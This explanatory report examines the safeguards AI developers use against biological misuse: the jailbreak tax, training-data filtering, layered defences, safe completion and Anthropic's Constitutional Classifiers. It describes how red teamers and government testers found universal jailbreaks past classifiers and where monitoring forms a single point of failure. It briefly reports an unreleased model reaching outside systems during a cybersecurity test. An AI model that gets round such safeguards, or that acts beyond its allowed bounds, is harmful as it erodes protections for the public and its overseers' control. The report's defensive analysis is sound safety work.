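Earlier studies had found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Some researchers hoped this loss would provide another kind of protection, because if it were large enough, a jailbroken frontier model would be no more useful than a weaker open-weight model that an attacker could download.

The Anthropic paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaking caused an average relative drop in score of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at full reasoning effort. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, a 33.1% drop would reduce its score to about 54%, and a 7.7% drop to about 74%.

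This matters for safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a model is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not assume a jailbreak will meaningfully reduce the model's abilities. The reduction was smallest in the most capable model they tested, where developers would most need it. Anthropic has since released stronger models, in which the reduction may be even smaller.

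The tests behind these averages used multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore do more damage to the sustained help that a novice would need. But this test covered only one task, and a safety case has to allow for attackers who do better than average. For now, it is safer to assume that a jailbroken frontier model is still stronger than an open-weight one.

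### Protections that stay with open weights

Some protections are built into a model's weights, so they remain after someone downloads it. The most promising is removing hazardous material from the training data. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge intact, so an attacker who removes the refusals can use all of it. Removing the refusals gives an attacker much less if the model was never trained on the hazardous material.

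The main evidence for filtering training data dates from 2025. Tse and colleagues cite three studies from that year, including one from Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance*, which tested filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models. They conclude that models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to restore harmful abilities far better than models patched after training. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

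A model trained on little material about a pathogen will probably be less useful for closely related work, such as developing a vaccine against it. The developer of a proprietary model can keep that knowledge in the model and give vetted scientists access to it, but anyone can use whatever knowledge is left in a published model.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that it finds on the web or that a user uploads. A filtered model might still select and explain what matters in documents the user has found, but the user would have to know which documents to look for, and many novices would not. Researchers also can't yet reliably tell which training documents produce which abilities, so a developer may remove too little or too much.

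Later results from models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text are less encouraging. Evo 2 is an open-weight model of this kind, and its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which further training gave the model a modest ability of the kind this filtering was meant to prevent. In separate work with several universities and safety organisations, Scale AI also found that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

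These results show that leaving data out of training once does not guarantee that a model will continue to lack the related ability. They do not show that filtering fails equally in language models, which learn from different material and do different things. Filtering is probably most useful for making an ability harder to restore, since an attacker would need suitable data, computing power and enough expertise to judge whether the restored ability was any good.

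Other methods are less mature. Developers have tried to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but according to Tse and colleagues these techniques have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers are also trying to make safeguards so hard to remove that an attacker would need something closer to full retraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this work as promising, though robust results have so far been hard to achieve. A newer approach puts selected abilities in separate parts of a model, which the developer can leave out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

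Developers can publish a classifier along with the weights, but anyone running the model can switch the classifier off. It may still prevent accidental misuse, discourage people with little skill, and save honest companies from having to build their own.

None of these protections is certain to last, so what the developer does before publishing the weights matters a great deal. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.ai offered broader access through its own service, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still stop the release. Once the full weights are public, the model carries the same risks as any other open-weight model.

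Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for proprietary ones, and should judge a model by what a capable team could do with it after modifying it. Under this approach, a developer might reasonably offer a model through its own service without publishing the weights.

### Is it pointless to guard proprietary models?

Attackers can choose whichever model serves them best. SecureBio writes that when capable open-weight models are free to download, even the most robust safeguards on proprietary models "offer little practical security". SecureBio wants dangerous biological knowledge restricted and offers this as a warning, but someone else could use the same point to argue for dropping the safeguards.

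The argument is persuasive for help that open-weight models already give well. If a downloaded model can explain a standard method accurately, a refusal from Claude or GPT does little to stop a determined person, who can also try a more permissive service. The refusal still inconveniences honest users. It may stop people who act on impulse or don't know about the alternatives. That has some value, but they are probably not the most dangerous people.

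It is much weaker for help that only the strongest models can give. Novices often miss a model's mistakes, so a model that makes fewer of them helps them more, even if a weaker model answers every question. The difference could matter even more at Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, where a model could replace a world-leading specialist. The first model to cross that threshold will probably be proprietary. As long as its safeguards hold, an attacker cannot get that level of help from any model until an open-weight one catches up.

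Safeguards also give defenders time to prepare, although a few months are worth less in biology than in cybersecurity. AISI describes the cyber gap as a window in which defenders with access to the strongest models can prepare. They can use them to find and repair software flaws before attackers have anything as good. Biological defences take longer to build. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, but making such checks universal would take laws and international agreement, which could not be put in place from scratch in four months.

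The delay has other benefits in biology, but only if someone uses the time. Testers can examine a proprietary model to learn what people will probably be able to download a few months later, which gives governments a reason to start preparing early. If each new level of ability reaches unsupervised users four months later than it otherwise would, attackers also have four fewer months to use it before defences improve.

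Another problem with the argument is that both proprietary and open-weight developers can use it. A proprietary developer can say its safeguards hardly matter because open-weight models are available, and an open-weight developer can say its release adds little risk because people can jailbreak proprietary models. If each treats the other's model as the baseline, both can become less careful without either seeming to add risk.

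Small increases in risk can also add up. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with existing models to test its marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available. If ten releases each improve on the best available model by two points, each adds little, but the last is 20 points better than the model that preceded the first. Tse and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to review the cumulative trend. But they also recommend lighter checks for releases well below the proprietary frontier. When the frontier moves quickly, a model well below it can still be more capable than the models that prompted the first precautions.

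Fixed thresholds such as CB-1 help with this because they are based on how much a model helps, not how it ranks against other models. But they stay fixed only if developers also keep the baseline fixed. The control group in an uplift trial usually has internet access, which now includes access to downloadable models. If testers let that group use the latest open-weight model, the measured uplift of a proprietary model will shrink with each new open-weight release, even if the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

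## What layers of protection do developers use?

Anthropic and OpenAI protect their strongest models with several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. Engineers call this defence in depth. Some safeguards act while the user waits for an answer, some act later on the user's account, and others stop people from stealing the model.

### One request, from start to finish

Anyone who asks a proprietary model for detailed help growing a dangerous virus to use as a weapon breaks rules they accepted when they opened their account. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits work on biological weapons, and OpenAI's rules also forbid users to bypass its safeguards. Rules alone will not stop a person who is planning an attack, but they give the company grounds to close the account.

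The request then reaches the model, which may refuse it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) sorts biological content into categories for this purpose. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to give help that has hardly any use except in weapons. The model should give only general answers to requests for dual-use help that would meaningfully advance work with a self-replicating agent. General scientific explanations fall into a low-risk category.

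OpenAI tested this training without the other safeguards, using prompts from experienced red teamers with relevant doctorates who were trying to defeat it. The model responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated "High" in biology. These prompts are much harder to handle than ordinary requests, but the other safeguards would still need to catch about one in eight of them. Anthropic says that many widely known universal jailbreaks can overcome the refusals of most current models unless classifiers also protect those models.

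Classifiers check both the request and the answer, because a request that looks harmless can still lead the model to write something hazardous. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out anything related to biology, then a slower reasoning model to categorize that content and decide whether the user could see it. When a classifier flags content, the user may get no answer, or a weaker model may answer instead, which is known as fallback. Anthropic chose fallback for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

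A single blocked request is weak evidence of bad intent, so OpenAI also looks at accounts. It scans conversations with ChatGPT agent for signs of misuse, and people with expertise in biological threats help review them. The company can ban a user, try to stop them from returning under another account and, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI expects a harmful project to need the model's help for weeks or months, so a ban could interrupt the project even after the user had obtained some answers. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI more recently trained Astra to apply stricter limits, covering more dual-use topics, for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

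Developers also look for jailbreaks outside their own services. Anthropic pays specialist companies to search hidden parts of the internet for universal jailbreaks, markets that sell them, and stolen access keys. Keys belonging to organisations exempt from the classifiers are especially worrying because a thief could use one to bypass the classifiers. OpenAI monitors social media, and both companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks.

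### Protecting the weights

All of these measures fail if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief then has, in effect, an open-weight frontier model.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Staff computers block unapproved software. Anthropic also limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this limit slows a theft and gives the security team much more time to notice it. Copying a hypothetical two terabytes of weights would take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but more than two days at ten megabytes per second.

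Anthropic designed these controls to protect against criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. They are not meant to withstand sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, and these include some of the attackers who could do the most with a stolen model.

OpenAI also limits the flow of data out of its systems, alongside access controls and monitoring, but describes its measures only in general terms.

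### Why several imperfect layers can beat one

A hypothetical example shows why layers help. Suppose the model's training stops 80% of harmful requests, classifiers stop 90% of the remainder, and account review catches half of the rest in time to prevent harm. The share that succeeds is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. A single safeguard would have to stop 99% of harmful requests to do as well.

This calculation assumes that the layers fail for unrelated reasons. If 5% of harmful requests exploit a weakness that all three layers share, all of those requests succeed, as do 1% of the others. The total is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, which is six times the rate without the shared weakness. Halving each layer's failure rate would only reduce the total to about 5.1%, because the shared weakness would remain.

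Even 6% is too low an estimate for a skilled attacker, who does not choose requests at random. A person who finds the shared weakness can use it every time, and then three layers offer no more protection than one. A universal jailbreak of a well-defended model has to work roughly this way, because it must repeatedly get past every layer that acts before the answer appears.

Layers can share weaknesses because developers often build several of them from the same materials. OpenAI used its categories of biological content to train ChatGPT agent, to build the classifiers around it and to select accounts for review. This makes the system consistent, but if the categories omit some dangerous kind of help, all three layers may miss it. OpenAI acknowledges that experts disagree about where to draw some of the boundaries. It considers the remaining risk small because it drew those boundaries cautiously,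 and it expects to block harmless content more often than it lets dangerous content through.

Outside testing of ChatGPT agent produced evidence for both parts of this argument. FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some layers but not all, as defence in depth intends. However, FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, making this monitoring a potential single point of failure.

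Layers of protection are most valuable when they use different evidence. For example, an investigator can find a jailbreak for sale online even if the classifier that screens text has flagged nothing. Account review is only partly independent. Reviewers can consider a user's whole history, but if automated systems choose which accounts they review, they may never see a user whose requests those systems missed.

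### When the stronger protections came in

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its earlier models had only the baseline, ASL-2, which included refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 added real-time classifiers, wider monitoring and much stronger security.

As the planning trial described earlier suggests, Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed this protection. Before the tests were complete, the company had decided to protect its next top model more heavily whether or not the evidence required it. It made this decision after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it judged safe enough under ASL-2, because it wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice with them. Anthropic said at the time that it might remove the protections if further testing showed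 that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but by February 2026 it had extended them to four newer models, including Opus 4.6. The smaller Haiku 4.5 remained under ASL-2.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic's classifiers at first dealt only with biological weapons. Anthropic concentrated on preventing the long series of detailed answers that a novice would need. It was not trying to stop every jailbreak that worked once or to hide single facts that anyone could look up.

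OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praised the company for acting before it had such evidence. OpenAI also prepared for the possibility that the model could help experts to make or modify known threats, a danger outside its formal definition of "High".

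Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested whether it helped people with no background in biosafety when its safeguards were on. Participants took two one-hour quizzes about making known biological threats, one with ordinary internet resources and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. On one quiz, people with the agent averaged 50.5%, compared with 44.7% for those without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9%, compared with 37.8%. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large benefit. The results are evidence against one, but a small benefit remains possible. Because the safeguards were on, the results also do not show how much the agent would help someone who had bypassed them.

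### From flat refusal to safe completion

OpenAI changed its refusal training when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it in full or refuse. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that this approach handles plainly malicious requests but works badly for dual-use ones, where the model has to guess what the user intends. In the paper's example, the older model o3 answered one version of a question about fireworks in full technical detail but refused another version that asked for the same information.

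The alternative, which OpenAI calls safe completion, trains the model to judge its own answer instead of the user's motives. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous detail, or decline, explaining why and suggesting something safer. If the user states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even general information it would otherwise give.

During training, a scoring system rates each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), and the model's reward is *h* × *s*. A detailed answer to a dual-use question might be as helpful as possible but clearly dangerous, so its reward would be 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while a careful general explanation might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the explanation. If the system added the scores instead, a dangerous answer could earn a high reward just by being very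 helpful.

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. Because these models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained a smaller pair that differed only in the type of safety training, which gives better evidence of that training's effect. They found that safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for malicious ones. It also made the safe answers more helpful and the remaining mistakes less severe. But the prompts covered many subjects besides biology, and OpenAI was grading its own method, so the averages do not show how well it works for difficult virology questions.

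This method is also limited in biology because the model must know how much detail would help an attacker, and specialists can disagree about that. If the scoring system misjudges it, the model will learn the same mistake. The model may then reveal too much in a partial answer, whereas a refusal would reveal almost nothing even if the model had misunderstood the subject.

Safe completion seems sensible for the large middle ground of dual-use questions, provided that other layers check the result. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the model's refusals and adding explanations and constructive alternatives to them. OpenAI has continued with safe completion and reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. Fallback, used for Fable 5, is another approach, in which the user may still get a full answer, but from a model less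 able to help.

### What companies promise and what they have shown

Some of these promises now have legal weight. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's frontier AI law and other regulations. It keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the California law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI still based its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework, but in August the company said it was rewriting its safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

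Google, xAI and Meta set out their plans for biology in frameworks published in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework listed safety training, monitoring, account moderation and fixing jailbreaks among the measures the company might use once a model reached a dangerous level of ability. xAI described refusal training combined with filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its main models, relied more on deciding whether to release a model, and said it would hold back one that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack. These frameworks are older than the companies' current models, and a list of measures a company may use is weaker evidence than a test of the measures in use.

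Public evidence of what works is strongest for refusal training and classifiers, because testers can attack them directly and count the failures. Even then, a test may cover only part of the system. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, leave out the classifiers that protect it in normal use. The tests are useful for comparing the model with its predecessors, but they cannot show how often an attacker would defeat the whole system.

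A layer can also weaken when a company changes the model. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 goes along with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The classifiers around a model may make up for this, but a company cannot assume that safeguards tested with one model will protect the next one equally well.

There is less evidence about account bans. OpenAI ran two days of red-team activity on ChatGPT agent through its enforcement system, and every active red teamer was queued for human review and banned. The process can therefore catch people who attack the model intensively, but the test did not show whether it would catch a patient user who sent a few suspicious requests among many ordinary ones.

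Outsiders can check very little about how well developers secure their model weights. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safety claims, points out that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim about weight security. Anthropic has had independent audits and holds recognised security certificates, which are better evidence than its word alone. But a certificate mainly shows that a company follows accepted practices, which a capable thief may also know.

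### Anthropic's retreat from offline monitoring

Offline monitoring, one of the ASL-3 layers, lost importance within a year. It means checking conversations after they end. The user is no longer waiting, so the developer can use slower and more accurate classifiers than it can during a conversation. In May 2025, Anthropic called offline monitoring "an important backstop". It was meant to reveal jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers had missed, and to measure how often those classifiers failed or blocked harmless requests.

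In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found the monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize". It did not explain further. Perhaps the monitoring produced too many alerts that staff could not act on, or little information that other sources had not already reported. Either would be a fair reason to shift effort elsewhere. Anthropic did not say it had stopped the monitoring completely, and it kept its real-time classifiers and its checks on customers with exemptions.

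Without much offline monitoring, Anthropic relies more on bug bounties and online searches for jailbreaks. Bug bounties reveal a jailbreak when its finder wants the reward, and searches can find one that people share or sell. Neither is likely to expose an attacker who discovers a jailbreak alone and tells nobody. If the real-time classifiers also miss that person's requests, reviewing stored conversations later may be the best remaining way to detect the attacker.

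It also affects how reassuring the absence of known jailbreaks should be. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak that had defeated its ASL-3 classifiers since May 2025. Its searches of private forums had also found none, though the company acknowledged that they might not have reached the right places. This is reasonable evidence that such jailbreaks were not circulating widely, but much weaker evidence that nobody was using one in secret. Offline monitoring was best placed to detect that kind of secret use.

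## How do biology classifiers work, and how well do they hold?

With less offline monitoring, Anthropic depends more on the classifiers that check conversations in progress. The company calls them Constitutional Classifiers, and two technical papers describe how they work and how people have tried to defeat them. The papers' tests used questions about chemical weapons, or a mixture of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) questions, so they are somewhat indirect evidence about biology.

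### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of forbidden content, because without it a classifier could learn that a whole subject is dangerous and block a student's homework question along with a request for help making a weapon.

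A classifier needs many examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and harmful ones are too rare to collect in sufficient numbers. Anthropic therefore generates examples from the rules. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers vary the wording, language and style so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in any form. They also add new attacks invented by a model, and harmless requests collected from contractors to teach the classifier what normal use looks like.

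A developer can move the classifier's boundary fairly easily by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining, as Anthropic did in August 2026 to let Claude Fable 5 answer more harmless biology questions. But, as with OpenAI's categories of biological content, anything the rules omit may also be missing from the training.

### Screening an answer as the model writes it

The first version used two classifiers, one to check the user's request and one to check the model's answer. The output classifier checked the answer token by token, because chat services display text as the model produces it and users would dislike waiting for a check on the finished answer. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

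Training the output classifier was awkward because each example had a single label, harmful or harmless, which applied to the whole answer. The classifier had to predict that label from the opening words onward. Sharma and colleagues began by scoring each position separately, then gradually gave more weight to the highest score so far. If *s*ₜ is the score at token *t*, the blended score is

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

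where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose the scores for three tokens are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. With ω at 0.5, the blended score at the third token is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. By the end of training it would be 0.7.

Using the maximum matches how the system works in practice, since one score above the threshold ends the answer even if later scores would have been low. The researchers did not start with it because the classifier would have learned from only one token at a time, which can make training unstable. The maximum also makes a long harmless answer more likely to be stopped by mistake than a short one, because every token is another chance to cross the threshold.

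### The prototype that nobody fully broke

Anthropic tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by paying people to attack it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours on the ten-question test described earlier, though the estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

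Partial success was less rare, with nine of the reports passing the halfway mark for detail on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six, even across several reports. The questions varied in difficulty. More than 30 reports included answers to the easiest one, but only four included answers to the hardest, so a different set of ten questions could have produced a different result.

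The main weakness of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be offered as a product. A filter that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate.

The contest's design affected the result in both directions. Participants earned the full reward for an answer with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for better ones. But the organisers also told them which answers had passed and usually let them try again, which made the task easier than a real attack. Some of the reports got their high scores by exploiting the automated grading, and the researchers thought many of those answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

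Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's result to illustrate what the classifiers might do to a real project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Like the earlier thirty-question example, this calculation treats the steps as independent, and it also assumes that the attacker needs help with every one. The protection is greatest against novices, because someone who could do half the steps alone would need only five answers, and the chance of getting them all would rise to 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

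The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many participants had changed their questions so much that they were no longer asking for the dangerous information. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%, but adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

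### A version people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. They expanded the list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and based the classifiers on a smaller, cheaper model. To test it, they generated about 10,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at chemical-weapons questions. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but it could also be an underestimate.

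A fixed list of prompts is an easier test than a person who learns from each failure. But the bar for a successful attack was low, since an answer could count if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted one. None of the researchers' methods for disguising a prompt worked on all ten questions. The 4.4% therefore measures how often an attack got something through, and is weak evidence of how often an attacker could get help with a whole project.

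The 0.38-point figure is also too low for classifiers guarding against biological misuse at the time, because this version dealt only with chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider CBRN rules, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, which is between four and five times as much but still far below the prototype's 44%.

### The public demonstration

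The public contest mentioned earlier, held in February 2025, gave anyone a week to attack a model guarded by the classifiers. Its eight questions all concerned chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

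Sharma and colleagues point out that the attackers had advantages they would lack in real life. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, while someone planning an attack would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and closed the gaps those users found.

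Still, the 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, so they don't show how long one jailbreak takes. Later paid testing of classifiers of the same design gives a better estimate. Participants found four jailbreaks that answered all eight of the test's questions with at least half the detail. By their own account, these took an average of 27 hours each, less than a week's work for a skilled person.

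However, jailbreaks of the kind that evaded this design could make the model much less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult multiple-choice science exam from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, respectively; guessing would score about 25%. Anthropic later measured much smaller losses in Opus 4.6.

### Judging the question and the answer together

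*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper by Sharma and colleagues, describes replacing separate checks on requests and answers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request as the answer is being generated. This helps because an answer can look harmless alone but plainly harmful next to the question that prompted it. The new system was harder to evade but needed 50% more computation than the old one.

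Developers split the work into two stages to save money. A cheap check screens every exchange, and a more accurate one screens only those the first flags. The first check can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check, not a refusal. The first stage of OpenAI's filter, described earlier, flags anything about biology, while Anthropic's flags signs of an attack. An ordinary biology question should therefore reach OpenAI's second stage but usually not Anthropic's.

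In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations, that help to determine the next token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

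*p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This calculation takes very little computing power. For an example model with 27 billion parameters, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

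A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens each have a total of −2, which suggests harmless text, and one stray token has a total of +8. Alone, the stray token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average of the 16 totals is about −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%, so the answer continues.

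The researchers also changed how they train the probe. A harmful exchange often begins innocently, but its label applies to all of it, so ordinary training would push the probe towards flagging harmless openings. The new method gives most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then classify an innocent opening as harmless, and it is penalized heavily for confidently flagging a harmless exchange.

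If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines it too. The system combines their two totals, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. If the probe's total is +2 and the classifier's is −3, the result is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% probability of harm. Whether the system would block that exchange depends on the threshold.

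Combining the probe with a classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from past red teaming, the pair stopped more attacks than two classifiers did and used less compute. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final answer. That is plausible, but the exchanges came from attacks on earlier systems, so they don't show how well the probe would work against people trying to fool it.

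### Is the new system more robust?

Sharma and colleagues compared the old design with three steps towards the new one. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| Design | Cost, relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
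|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. The rate of discovery was about a quarter of the old design's, but the counts are very small. At the old rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs were also protecting different Claude models, and for the last two designs the researchers replaced half the questions and changed the rewards. The final design is probably more robust than the old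 one, but the evidence for this is moderate.

The reduction in computation is much clearer. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the version it tested in early 2025. A check that adds so little can run on every conversation, and the company has less reason to exempt products to save money.

The size of the fall in refusals depends on the starting point. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct if the starting point is the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. But the researchers also measured the old design refusing only 0.073% of real traffic in its first week of use, which makes the drop about 32%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% rate was measured over a month in which the new system ran silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check. These averages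 cover all users, but the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Why most alarms are false

Almost nobody who talks to a chatbot wants a weapon, so most alarms from even an accurate classifier are false. Suppose a service has ten million conversations, ten of them harmful, and its classifier detects 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch nine harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones (0.001 × 9,999,990). Only about one alarm in 1,100 will be correct.

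The developer can change these numbers by moving the threshold. The detection and false positive rates below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations detected | Harmless conversations flagged | Catches out of ten | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 7 | about 1,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 9.9 on average | about 100,000 |

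Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches, on average, 0.9 more harmful conversations and adds 90,000 false alarms. If each false alarm wastes a minute, users lose 1,500 hours. Stopping a serious attack would seem to justify that loss, but most harmful conversations would never have led to one, and a scientist who cannot use the model at all loses far more than a minute. The right threshold depends on how much damage the model could help someone do. For its strongest models, Anthropic deliberately blocks some content that is very likely harmless.

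Using two checks in sequence can improve on any single threshold in the table. Suppose the first check uses the low threshold and sends everything it flags to a second check, which confirms 95% of the real cases and clears 95% of the false alarms. Together they would catch 9.4 harmful conversations on average and block about 5,000 harmless ones, catching more and wrongly blocking fewer than the medium threshold alone. The second check is more expensive to run, but it has to process only about 1% of the traffic. As with other layers, the benefit shrinks if the two checks make the same mistakes.

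A better classifier can reduce both missed attacks and false positives, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Sharma and colleagues held the false positive rate fixed and found that larger classifiers, and those trained on more data, generally stopped more attacks.

The arithmetic also limits what a developer can infer from an alarm. In the example with the medium threshold, banning everyone the classifier flagged would remove more than 1,000 innocent people for each guilty one. Repeated alarms are stronger evidence, but false alarms do not occur at random. A virologist may ask similar questions every day and set off the classifier each time, so two false alarms in a row are more likely than the one-in-a-million chance that randomness would imply.

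For the same reason, the false positive rate can be low on average but high for the people most affected. If 1% of conversations concern biology and all the false positives occur in them, an overall rate of 0.1% means that about 10% of biology conversations are wrongly flagged.

### What a failed attack can show

Government testers and other outside experts have since used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for classifiers that Anthropic had deployed, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Sharma and colleagues. They defeated the two-stage design without a probe, among others. That system had appeared to resist universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's paid programme, where participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that drew out all eight answers in full detail.

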